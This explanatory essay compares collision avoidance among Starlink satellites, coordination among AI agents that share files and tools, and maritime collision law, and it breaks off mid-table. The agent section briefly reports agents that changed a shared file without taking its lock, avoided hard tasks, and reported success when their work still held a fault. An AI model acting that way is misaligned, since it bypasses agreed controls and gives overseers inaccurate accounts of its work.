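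Fleet growth explains only part of the increase in maneuvers. Judging by the rates per satellite in the latest filing by SpaceX (2026), the fleet grew from a little over 4,000 satellites to about 9,800. That alone would have multiplied the number of maneuvers by 2.4, but the number grew eightfold, so each satellite now maneuvers more than three times as often.

Until the end of 2025, the number of avoidance maneuvers jumped only when SpaceX tightened its threshold. In the second half of 2023, the number fell slightly even though the fleet had grown by about 1,000 satellites. It then doubled under the new threshold of 1 in a million. According to Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris, it would have stayed at about 25,000 under the old threshold (Pultarova, 2024, *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*).

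The formula makes his estimate plausible. If misses are spread evenly around a satellite, the number within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. In the earlier example, tightening the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million then increases maneuvers by 37 percent if *σ* is 100 metres and by 143 percent if it is 1 km.

The jump in early 2025 is harder to explain. By the same calculation, lowering the threshold from 1 in a million to 3 in 10 million would add only 14 to 31 percent more maneuvers, but the number nearly tripled. Forecast errors of several kilometres could account for more of the increase. De Selding warns in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the threshold change makes it hard to draw conclusions about traffic in orbit.

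The probability threshold stayed the same during the latest increase in maneuvers. Alta Grove reports a threshold of 3 in 10 million for the previous half-year as well, when maneuvers rose by only 3 percent. In the latest half-year they rose by 39 percent, while the fleet grew by perhaps 18 percent. Other operators' satellites contributed, and just ten of them caused about 13,500 of the maneuvers. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, and a change in those could have had an effect.

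Frequent maneuvers make it harder for all operators to predict where satellites will be. Pultarova cites a study by the tracking company COMSPOC, which found that a satellite can be up to 40 km from its forecast position in the days after a maneuver. Other operators then plan around a path the satellite no longer follows.

The small collision risk left after each maneuver also adds up. In Pultarova (2026), *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Lewis estimates that risk at about one in a million. With 355,000 maneuvers a year, that would mean a 30 percent annual chance of at least one collision. An earlier paper of his put the chance at more than 10 percent for a fleet of this size. Starlink had no collisions by September 2025, according to O'Callaghan, but a few years without one can't rule out either estimate.

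### Aeolus, OneWeb and an unannounced maneuver

In late August 2019, forecasts showed a possible collision between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, an Earth observation satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA). Borowitz and colleagues recount that ESA contacted SpaceX about a week ahead. The probability of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX said it did not plan to move its satellite. When the probability rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, ESA wrote again and got no answer. ESA then raised Aeolus by about 350 metres, and the Starlink satellite did not manoeuvre. SpaceX later said a bug in its email system had kept its team from receiving the messages.

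In spring 2021, a satellite of the internet company OneWeb climbed through the altitude of SpaceX's Starlink satellites on the way to its own orbit. OneWeb told the press that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance because SpaceX could do nothing to prevent a collision, so OneWeb had to move. SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had asked for the system to be off during its maneuver, and that the probability of a collision never reached the threshold for moving. In both accounts, the automatic system was off while the OneWeb satellite moved, which removed the risk that both satellites would maneuver at once.

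In *Stargaze*, SpaceX describes how its automatic system responded in late 2025 to a satellite whose operator shared no forecasts. Until five hours before the closest approach, the expected miss distance was about 9,000 metres. The other satellite then maneuvered, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change with a system, also called Stargaze, that uses the star-tracking cameras on its own satellites to observe other objects. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance maneuver.

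If screenings run every eight hours, there is a 3 in 8 chance that none falls in the last five hours. SpaceX's claim that older methods would not have been fast enough is therefore plausible, although it comes from the company's own product announcement. SpaceX does not name the other operator. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) mentions a scare in December involving an unannounced maneuver by a Chinese satellite, which may or may not be the same event.

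Late information was already the main cause of missed maneuvers before Stargaze. Space Intel Report (2024) describes 100 cases between June and November 2024 in which a Starlink satellite did not maneuver to reduce collision risk. In 93 of them, the warning came too late. Some of these involved debris or solar storms, which change the drag on satellites, and seven involved satellites that maneuvered late without cooperating. A faster computer on the Starlink satellite would not have helped when the warning arrived after the last chance to move.

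### SpaceX moves and NASA holds course

Under the 2021 agreement, SpaceX's satellites move out of the way, so NASA's are in effect stand-on agents. According to Hejduk and colleagues, NASA must include any planned maneuver in its shared forecasts at least 24 hours ahead and then keep to the plan. This notice leaves time for the screening, which runs every eight hours, and SpaceX can plan around a path that NASA will follow.

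Hejduk and colleagues, who include staff of both organisations, call the arrangement effective. But one side makes all the maneuvers and the other can't change its plans at short notice, so it works only if one side is willing to be slow. Starlink's onboard software recalculates each satellite's path about every ten minutes, or 48 times between screenings. If two fleets both do this, neither operator knows what the other's satellites have just decided. Making one fleet responsible for avoidance doesn't solve the problem, because the other may be making a routine orbit correction at the same moment.

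SpaceX has another arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's altitude. The passing satellite is responsible for avoidance early on, and Starlink takes over nearer the closest approach. Because each side acts in its own period, they are less likely to move at the same time. Starlink, the faster side, acts last and can correct what the slower one missed. SpaceX reports that outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year.

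### The Starling tests

NASA's Starling mission consists of four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers. Their orbit brought them close to some Starlink satellites, so NASA and SpaceX developed a way for two automated fleets to coordinate. Each fleet submits its planned paths to a computer on the ground, which is meant to screen each new path within a minute.

The designers first considered accepting only paths that caused no dangerous conjunctions with those already on file. This first-come, first-served rule penalizes operators that update often. Suppose drag puts two satellites on a collision course. Whichever operator submits the next update will discover the conflict and have to move. If one updates hourly and the other daily, the hourly one has to move about 47 times out of 48. An operator could avoid maneuvers by reporting less often, which would make everyone's forecasts worse.

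They chose instead a shared list of conjunctions, where an operator can claim or refuse responsibility for each one. Once one operator claims a conjunction, the other should avoid changing course until the satellites have passed. If one refuses, for instance because its satellite has no working thruster, the other knows it has to act. Operators can agree on their own priority rules, and their licensing authorities can check the records afterwards.

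Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge that a fast operator could exploit the list. If one operator must commit 24 hours before the closest approach and the other only 12, the faster one can always wait until the slower one has to claim. They leave it to licensing authorities to prevent this.

NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver by itself. This shows that the exchange can work when one side yields. NASA's account doesn't give the number of encounters or failures. The test plan also called for people to handle serious conjunctions manually, so the experiment excluded the hardest cases.

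Fast screening has since become more widely available. The US Office of Space Commerce says its service returns results in two to five minutes (*TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*). SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

### Five rules for 5,824 satellites

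Borowitz and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and NASA, simulated what would happen if everyone followed a right-of-way rule. They simulated one year under each of five rules, using 5,824 satellites that were working in early 2023. The rules used mass, type of owner or country to decide which satellite had to maneuver, and catalogue numbers to settle ties. The simulation left out debris and conjunctions within any of the five largest fleets.

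| Who moves | Maneuvers | Commercial | Civil government | Military | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More massive satellite | 9,747 | 88.2% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Less massive satellite | 9,716 | 82.6% | 11.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Military first, then civil government | 9,534 | 85.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Commercial and university before government | 10,168 | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
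| US satellite | 9,805 | 81.9% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| *Share of all satellites* | | *86.3%* | *6.8%* | *3.7%* | *3.2%* |

The total number of maneuvers hardly depends on the rule, because each conjunction leads to one maneuver, whichever satellite makes it. Borowitz and colleagues suggest that the fairest rules make either the less massive satellite or the US satellite move, since each type of owner then does roughly its share of the maneuvers. This is a narrow test of fairness, because the US rule passes it even though it puts the duty on one country whenever its satellites are involved. The simulation also assumed that every satellite could move, but the mass rule gives 207 maneuvers to university satellites, many of which have no thrusters.

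Fuel use differs more. Borowitz and colleagues found that it was significantly higher when the more massive satellite moved, mainly because of older satellites with traditional thrusters. Under their assumptions, a traditional thruster uses about 25 times as much fuel as an electric one to produce the same change in speed in a satellite of the same mass. Starlink's satellites are heavier than many others but have electric thrusters, so they can make many maneuvers on little fuel.

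The published changes in speed are less reliable. Under three of the rules, government satellites averaged about 0.12 m/s per maneuver and commercial ones about 2.6 m/s. Under the less-massive and US rules, satellites of every owner type averaged about 2.7 m/s. A priority rule can't change a satellite's thrusters, so this looks like an error in the table.

### When operators don't comply

In *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some operators ignore the rules. They simulated one month with 67,626 objects, including fleets that don't exist yet. One rule, from an industry group called the Space Safety Coalition, generally makes the more maneuverable satellite move. Another splits the maneuver equally between the two satellites, and a third makes both move in directions that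 depend on their positions.

When half of the required maneuvers were missing, the expected number of collisions a year was 0.55 under the coalition's rule and between 8 and 11 under the two shared rules. Most of this gap comes from the assumption that the other satellite moved if the responsible one didn't under the coalition's rule, while neither moved if one failed to comply under the shared rules. In reality, a satellite that had agreed to make half of a maneuver might still make its half, or all of it if it learned in time that the other would not move.

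The simulation also treated every satellite as already in its working orbit, although the coalition has separate provisions for satellites on their way up or down. It therefore did not test the situation that brought OneWeb and SpaceX into conflict.

### The same deadlines for everyone

In the simulation of five rules, every operator received its warning 72 hours before the closest approach, and the responsible satellite maneuvered 24 hours before it. The later study changed the maneuver time to 48 hours before the closest approach but still used the same time for every operator. Neither study can show what happens when one operator reacts within an hour and another needs a day.

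The late-2025 event would not have appeared in the simulation, because the forecast miss distance was a safe 9 km at both 72 and 24 hours, and the dangerous maneuver came 19 hours after the simulated deadline. The simulation also can't show how often two fast satellites would move into each other, or whether operators would delay to make others move.

The fuel results also depend on the deadline. A small change in speed Δ*v* shifts a satellite along its orbit by about 3Δ*v* times the elapsed time. To reach the simulation's target distance of 10 km, a satellite needs a change of about 4 cm/s if it acts 24 hours ahead and 23 cm/s if it acts 4 hours ahead. The later maneuver uses six times as much fuel, but waiting for better forecasts might make many maneuvers unnecessary. Finding out which effect is larger would require a simulation that gives operators different deadlines, updates the forecasts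 as time passes, and lets satellites change course after the first warning.

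## Do locks and priority rules work for AI agents that share files and tools?

A satellite operator may plan around a forecast that another operator's maneuver has already made wrong. AI agents that share files have the same problem. The agents here are language models with tools, such as a command line, that let them read and change files by themselves. They can collide in two ways:

- In a stale read, an agent acts on something it read earlier, although another agent has changed it since.
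- In a lost update, two agents open the same version of a file and edit their own copies. Whoever saves last overwrites the other's work.

Both are failures of safety. Locks can prevent them, but agents that wait for each other's locks can deadlock.

### The renamed function

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, give an example of a stale read:

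1. Agent A reads the file utils.py, which contains a function called f_A. It starts to write another file, main.py, that will use this function.
2. While A is still working out its code, agent B renames the function to func_A.
3. A saves main.py, which still asks for f_A. The program fails because no function has that name any more.

Neither agent made a mistake, given the information it had. If A had finished first, B would have found the old name in main.py and could have changed it too. If B had finished first, A would have read the new name. Database engineers consider the result of simultaneous work correct if the agents could also have produced it by taking turns.

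Giving each agent its own files to edit does not prevent this collision. A changed only main.py and B changed only utils.py, but A relied on a file that B was free to change.

### Minutes of thought, milliseconds of action

A language model may reason for seconds or minutes before it acts, but its tools change a file in milliseconds. This makes the conflict window, the time between reading a file and acting on it, far longer than in ordinary software.

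Suppose other agents change something A relies on, at random times but once every ten minutes on average. If A's window is 10 milliseconds, the chance of a change within it is about 1 in 60,000. If A thinks for three minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent.

Yang and colleagues suggest that faster models would help by shortening the window. If only A becomes twice as fast, its risk does fall, to 14 percent, but it also changes files more often, which raises the risk for the other agents. If all the agents become twice as fast, each window is half as long but changes come twice as often, so the risk per task is still 26 percent. The agents also complete twice as many tasks an hour, so they have twice as many collisions an hour.

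### How much of the trouble is timing?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers attribute to poor communication between agents are timing problems of this kind. They cite an audit that classed 36.9 percent of failures as misalignment between agents, and they trace this category to stale reads and inconsistent data. The figure alone does not support this explanation, because agents can also misunderstand each other when they take turns. They also note that current benchmarks cannot separate timing failures from failures of ability.

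Yang and colleagues reply to four opposing views. One is that capable models will resolve conflicts by talking to each other. The researchers answer that with enough agents some conflict is nearly certain however good the models are, that negotiation uses a lot of resources, and that nobody can audit a habit encoded in a model's weights. Another view is that databases solved this problem long ago. The researchers reply that database methods make programs wait or start again, which wastes little time when a task takes milliseconds but a lot when it takes minutes.

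Some engineers would let software merge all edits automatically, so that every agent ends up with the same files. Yang and colleagues object that identical files can still contain a program that doesn't work. The fourth view is that programmers already have the tools they need, such as separate branches and automated tests. Yang and colleagues call these tools valuable starting points but want versions designed for agents.

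This last view has the most support, at least for writing code. Yang and colleagues themselves report that in a system called CAID, agents with separate working copies scored 63.3 percent, a single agent 57.2 percent and agents in a shared workspace 55.5 percent. The separate copies used an ordinary feature of Git, the version control software most programmers use.

### Five philosophers and five forks

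*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic deadlock puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time and hold it, each waits forever for the right one.

Each philosopher is a separate copy of the model. In each of up to 30 steps, it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A philosopher who gets both forks eats and then puts them down. In one version all five act at once, and in the other they take turns. These are the deadlock rates without any messages between philosophers, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

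| Model | Runs of each version | All act at once | Take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

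No model did better than random moves when all the philosophers acted at once. When they took turns, Claude's failures were mostly standoffs in which the philosophers kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. A model could have zeros in the last column and still do poorly. GPT-5.2's five philosophers ate only about 3.5 meals in total per run when they took turns.

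The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.27 |
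| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| Rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

One round of messages is probably too few because all the philosophers announce their plans at once and can't revise them. Three rounds let them settle who goes first, but take four to five times as many calls to the model. Nothing on the table changes while they talk, whereas other agents in a shared folder would keep changing files.

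Chance can explain most of the effect of group size, because a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork. For five philosophers, a deadlock rate of 90 percent over 30 steps is about 7.4 percent per step. If ten philosophers choose independently, the chance per step is the square of that, 0.55 percent, which gives 15 percent over 30 steps, compared with a measured rate of 10 percent.

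Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their evidence shows that the protocol matters a great deal, but the model matters too. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs and Gemini deadlocked in 90 percent, and the intervals around those rates are far apart. They also tried most of the changes only on Gemini.

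### Why the lowest number doesn't help

DPBench has a fixed priority rule. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. This doesn't prevent deadlock, because when all five reach for their left forks, they reach for five different forks and the rule doesn't apply. Each then wants a fork that a neighbour already holds, and the rule doesn't require anyone to give up a fork.

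Under the successful rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. Some neighbours then want the same fork first, and the one who doesn't get it waits without holding a fork. The five can therefore never hold one fork each, so deadlock is impossible as long as they all follow the rule.

Philosophers may still starve under the priority rule. If each is hungry again right after eating, two neighbours who share a first fork reach for it together whenever it becomes free, and the lower-numbered one always wins. Two of the five would never eat. This fits the benchmark results, where the rule had the lowest fairness score of any condition. Giving a contested fork to whoever has waited longest would prevent the starvation.

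Newer models can produce the textbook solution. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a protocol for seven philosophers, and the first version had them pick up their forks in a safe order. This test was easier than DPBench's because one model wrote the rules for all the philosophers in advance.

### Twenty agents and one shared file

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had the same problem with locks on a larger scale. Its agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

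If there was only one lock, each agent must have held it for a third to half of its working time. Lin writes that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

Cursor then tried optimistic control, in which agents read freely but can't save if the file has changed since they last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts. The check itself may have contributed, since a small change takes less time and is less likely to be rejected.

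In the end Cursor divided the roles. Planner agents explore the code and create tasks, and worker agents each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. According to Lin, hundreds of workers could then save to the same branch "with minimal conflicts", and they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor published no counts of conflicts or waiting times, so this is only a company's description of its own product. The claim is plausible because planners that hand out separate tasks prevent many conflicts.

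### An order fixed at launch

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of locks and optimistic control in a controlled experiment. They built ten pairs of conflicting office and server tasks and ran each pair ten times per method, using agents based on DeepSeek v4 flash.

In one pair, agent A had to repair every program running a faulty version on a live group of servers. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of these programs. A listed the programs before B's copy existed, and B copied the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the new copy still had the fault.

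| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Time for the server pair | Server pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Order fixed at launch | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, 13 percent of runs ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run. Agents read widely when they start, so both held read locks on the same items, and neither could change an item until the other released its lock. Optimistic control forced an average of 0.95 restarts per run and used 83 percent more tokens, the units of text that users pay for.

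The last method, CoAgent, uses a fixed priority rule but doesn't make the lower-ranked agent wait. Both agents start at once. When the higher-ranked agent changes something the other has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In the server example, B corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest.

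The notices must go in one direction so that agents don't keep triggering each other. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. Agent 1 has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each responds to the other's changes, they keep halving the values forever. If only agent 2 responds, agent 1 sets *x* to 4, agent 2 corrects *y* to 2, and both stop.

CoAgent's final results were about 5 percentage points less accurate than when the agents ran one after the other, because in five of the hundred runs an agent wrongly dismissed a conflict notice. This partly supports the view that capable models can resolve conflicts as long as they are notified of them. The method also requires every tool to declare what it reads and changes, and to provide a way to undo its changes. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone, so the lower-ranked agent must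 wait until every higher-ranked agent has finished before taking them.

A fast agent behind a slow one might therefore finish most of its work early and then wait to send a single email. If the agent ahead keeps revising its decisions, the one behind also has to keep making repairs. Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents running the same model, so their results don't show how much waiting and repair work there would be when speeds differ.

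### Locks don't record what is finished

A lock can stop two agents from doing the same task at the same time, but not one after the other. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested this with up to 32 agents. They were simple scripts that picked abstract tasks from a shared pool, not language models. These are the results with 32:

| Coordination | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
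|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

In a separate run with more conflict, locks alone led to 180 repeated tasks, compared with 36 without any coordination. The exact numbers are weak evidence about real agents, and Sarkar was testing his own tool. But any agents that rely on locks alone could repeat work this way, because a released lock doesn't show the next agent that the work is done.

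Unlike the scripts, language models may not always check the shared record. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two Codex agents that shared a log of their attempts while rewriting a software library. One read the log only at the start of its session, and the two submitted the same improvement within two minutes of each other. Later, one agent posted a note claiming a direction of work, but they still duplicated each other's work because the other agent would have seen the claim only if it had reread the right note.

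### When every edit merges

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) avoided file locks. Its agents edited a shared document whose software merges all changes automatically, as in an online document that several people edit together. Pugachev ran six small web programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each 50 times with agents working in sequence and 50 times with up to five working in parallel, for 600 trials.

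Every edit merged, but in some runs the code still contained conflicts such as duplicate definitions and mismatched data types. Pugachev estimates that 5 to 10 percent of runs had such conflicts, based on inspecting 60 runs. But he also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which can't average less than 20 percent, so the true rate may be much higher than his estimate.

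Working in parallel also didn't reliably save time. It was 21 percent faster for a tic-tac-toe game, 39 percent slower for a program that displays algorithms, and 13 percent slower on average. Pugachev argues that the average slowdown was mainly because parallel agents wrote more code, up to 189 percent more.

The agents claimed tasks by writing their name next to one, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking whether their name was still there. Pugachev proves that no two agents can both succeed, provided that all changes have arrived by the time of the check. But he reports that changes took 50 milliseconds to arrive in the median case and 200 in the slowest 5 percent. If a rival's claim arrives after the check, both agents can believe they have the task. (He also gives a figure of under 10 milliseconds, so it's unclear how often this could happen.)

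### What the remedies miss

An agent that crashes while holding a lock blocks the others forever, so designers often let locks expire. Pugachev's system releases a claim after 120 seconds. But if an agent needs three minutes to think, its lock expires while it is still working, and another agent may start on the same file. The software can renew the lock while the model is thinking, as Sarkar's tool allows, but then it has to detect when an agent is stuck. Sarkar's locks are also only advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

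A version check at the moment of saving catches lost updates. It would not have caught the renamed function, because nobody else had changed main.py when A saved it. To catch that, the check would have to cover every file A had read. Agents read so many files that many harmless changes would then count as conflicts, and the software cannot detect some reads. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that could not detect 74 percent of its agents' reads.

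Version checks can also starve slow agents, which in effect gives fast agents priority without any rule that says so. If a relevant change occurs every ten minutes on average, an agent that needs three minutes can save its work in 74 percent of attempts. An agent that needs 30 minutes succeeds in 5 percent, so it would need about 20 attempts, or ten hours, to save its work.

Separate branches let each agent work on its own copy and merge the result later. Git reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines. The renamed function would merge without a warning, since the changes were in different files. Automated tests would catch the problem if any of them ran main.py. Branches don't help with live servers or payment systems, which agents can't copy and merge.

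### A protocol that a computer has checked

The remaining remedy is to plan and check the order of locks and messages before the agents start. In TraceFix, a language model writes a protocol for the task. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of the agents' steps, within set limits such as a maximum number of waiting messages. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the exact steps that led to it, and the language model repairs the protocol.

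Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks. The checker approved 30 protocols on the first attempt, including those for all nine tasks that involved only locks. It approved the rest after at most four repairs, and no check took longer than a minute. The deadlocks came from messages, for example when a coordinating agent finished before another agent had sent its last message.

The researchers tested the repairs by running 15 tasks with both the original and the repaired protocol. Deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress, fell from 31.1 to 14.1 percent of runs. Some runs still had these problems because the agents only had instructions to follow the steps in order. The monitoring software rejected locks and messages that were not in the protocol, but it did not check the order of steps.

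In the larger comparison, which used GPT-5 mini agents, software that managed every lock and message cut deadlock and livelock to 4.5 percent, from 8.8 percent under the looser monitoring. But the agents achieved all their goals in only 44.7 percent of runs, down from 81.5 percent, because they could no longer adapt when a tool failed. Agents with only a group chat did worst on both measures, with 32.6 percent deadlock or livelock and 29.3 percent full success.

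The model checker does not check for starvation or livelock, and it does not assess the quality of the agents' work. A protocol that passes could therefore still let one agent wait forever while the others pass the lock around. The checker also does not model how long a step takes, so its result holds for agents of any speed, as long as they follow the steps and stay within the assumed limits.

### Using fewer agents

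The simplest way to avoid collisions is to have one agent do the work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to up to 20 others working in the same folder. Each task was to build a complete program, scored by the share of hidden tests it passed. On randomly chosen tasks, extra agents raised the score by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, the single agent did at least as well.

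Extra agents helped more on hard tasks, but often for reasons that had little to do with working in parallel. On one database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47 percent of the tests and a group passed 77 percent. The single agent passed 75 percent when it was also told to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88 percent without that instruction, and extra agents added only 2 points.

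## How does the law share the duty to avoid a collision?

Traffic rules determine which agent has to move to avoid a collision. If the agents collide anyway, a court or an insurer separately divides the cost, and may put most of it on the agent that had priority.

In an invented case, two uncrewed survey boats are on crossing courses in a harbour. Boat A is coming from boat B's right, so A has priority. A's computer chooses a new heading ten times a second. B needs 3 seconds to measure A's movement, plan and begin a turn. B decides to turn right and pass behind A, but during those 3 seconds A makes thirty turns of 1 degree to the left, because its software keeps finding a slightly better route. A is now heading for the water where B planned to pass, and they collide. Repairs cost A's owner £40,000 and B's owner £20,000.

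### Duties for both boats

The sea rules give both boats duties. Under Rule 2 of the official US text, NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), a crew that has obeyed the other rules still answers for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances require. Crews must also allow for dangers, including the limitations of the vessels involved, that make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 2 doesn't excuse A's turns, because A makes them to get a slightly better route, not to avoid immediate danger.

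Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". In 1949, an English judge described this as a duty to act "handsomely", so that the other crew has no doubt what the vessel is doing. Lawyers still use the phrase, according to a 2022 judgment published by The National Archives.

Rule 17 covers the stand-on vessel, whose duty changes in three stages:

1. A must keep its course and speed.
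2. A may act as soon as it becomes apparent that B is not taking appropriate action.
3. A must act once the boats are so close that B can no longer avoid the collision alone.

If A acts in the second stage, it should, where possible, avoid turning left for a vessel on its left. B is on A's left and will normally try to pass behind A, so a left turn would take A towards B. B's duty to keep clear continues through all three stages.

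The 1972 rules added the second stage. Before then, the stand-on vessel had to hold its course until the third stage, which can be too late for a ship that turns slowly.

### Ships that only hold their course

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) simulated ships that follow the first stage of Rule 17 but not the other two. It tested 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships, and none collided when both followed the rules for giving way and standing on.

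In another version, one of the ships sailed a preset route and didn't react to the other. Of these encounters, 2.8 percent ended in a collision when the rule-following ship was a container ship, and 4.1 percent when it was a tanker. In every collision, the rule-following ship had priority and held its course, as the first stage requires, while the other ship failed to give way.

Krasowski and colleagues left out the duty to act at the last minute because it isn't needed if every ship follows the rules. They recommend adding an emergency mode for ships that are about to collide. Their percentages don't describe real traffic, because they deliberately chose dangerous encounters. None of the 49 close encounters from recorded US traffic led to a collision. They also didn't test how many of the collisions a last-minute maneuver would have prevented.

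The simulated ships also show why a stand-on vessel may need the second stage. At its maximum turning rate, the container ship takes about 26 seconds to turn 45 degrees, and the tanker takes about 101. If the tanker waits until the container ship no longer has time to avoid a collision, it will probably be too late for the tanker to avoid one either.

### Did boat A hold its course?

Before asking whether A did its duty as the stand-on vessel, a court would have to decide whether the crossing rules apply to a boat that keeps changing its heading. The UK's highest court considered a similar question after a collision outside the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving port at about 12 knots when it collided with the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting for a pilot and moving at about 2 knots on a varying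 course. *Alexandra 1* had *Ever Smart* on its right.

The lower courts decided that the crossing rules did not apply, partly because *Alexandra 1* was not on a steady course. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021). A ship's bearing is the compass direction in which it appears from another ship. If the bearing stays the same while the ships approach each other, they are at risk of collision, even if their headings change slightly. A crew can measure a bearing with a compass or radar, but may not notice that another ship has changed course. These two ships had been in sight of each other on a steady bearing for about 23 minutes.

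The court added that the stand-on vessel doesn't need to be on a steady course either, although the case did not depend on this. The crossing rules therefore still apply despite A's constant adjustments. If B's operator is unsure whether the bearing is changing, Rule 7 requires the operator to assume a risk of collision.

The UK Supreme Court noted that "course" can mean a vessel's overall progress over a period of time, so a wartime convoy that zigzags or a ship that swings from side to side in a rough sea can still be on one course. If A travels at 5 m/s and turns 1 degree left and then 1 degree back every tenth of a second, it stays within about a centimetre of its line, and a court would probably accept that as holding course.

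Thirty turns to the left do change A's course, however small each one is, because they leave A pointing 30 degrees away from its original heading. Under Rule 8, vessels should avoid "a succession of small alterations", which other crews can easily miss. Strictly, this applies only to alterations made to avoid a collision, so A more clearly breaches Rule 17.

A stand-on vessel may sometimes have to alter course to comply with another rule. Under the 2022 judgment, a ship that has strayed to the left side of a narrow channel should return to the right side, even while it has priority. This eases the conflict between the duty to hold course and the duty to keep to the right, but not the conflict that a third ship can create.

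### Too little time for three stages

The Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's view that the collision rules are meant to keep ships out of situations where crews must decide "without time for proper thought". The second stage of Rule 17 can begin only after the stand-on crew has had a chance to see the other vessel fail to give way, though the rule gives no times in seconds.

Suppose both boats detect the conflict at the same moment. B needs 3 seconds to respond, and A then has to watch for another 2 seconds to see whether B is turning. B takes 8 seconds to get clear once it starts to turn, so the third stage begins 8 seconds before the collision if B has not yet turned.

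| Warning before the collision | A must hold course | A may act | A must act |
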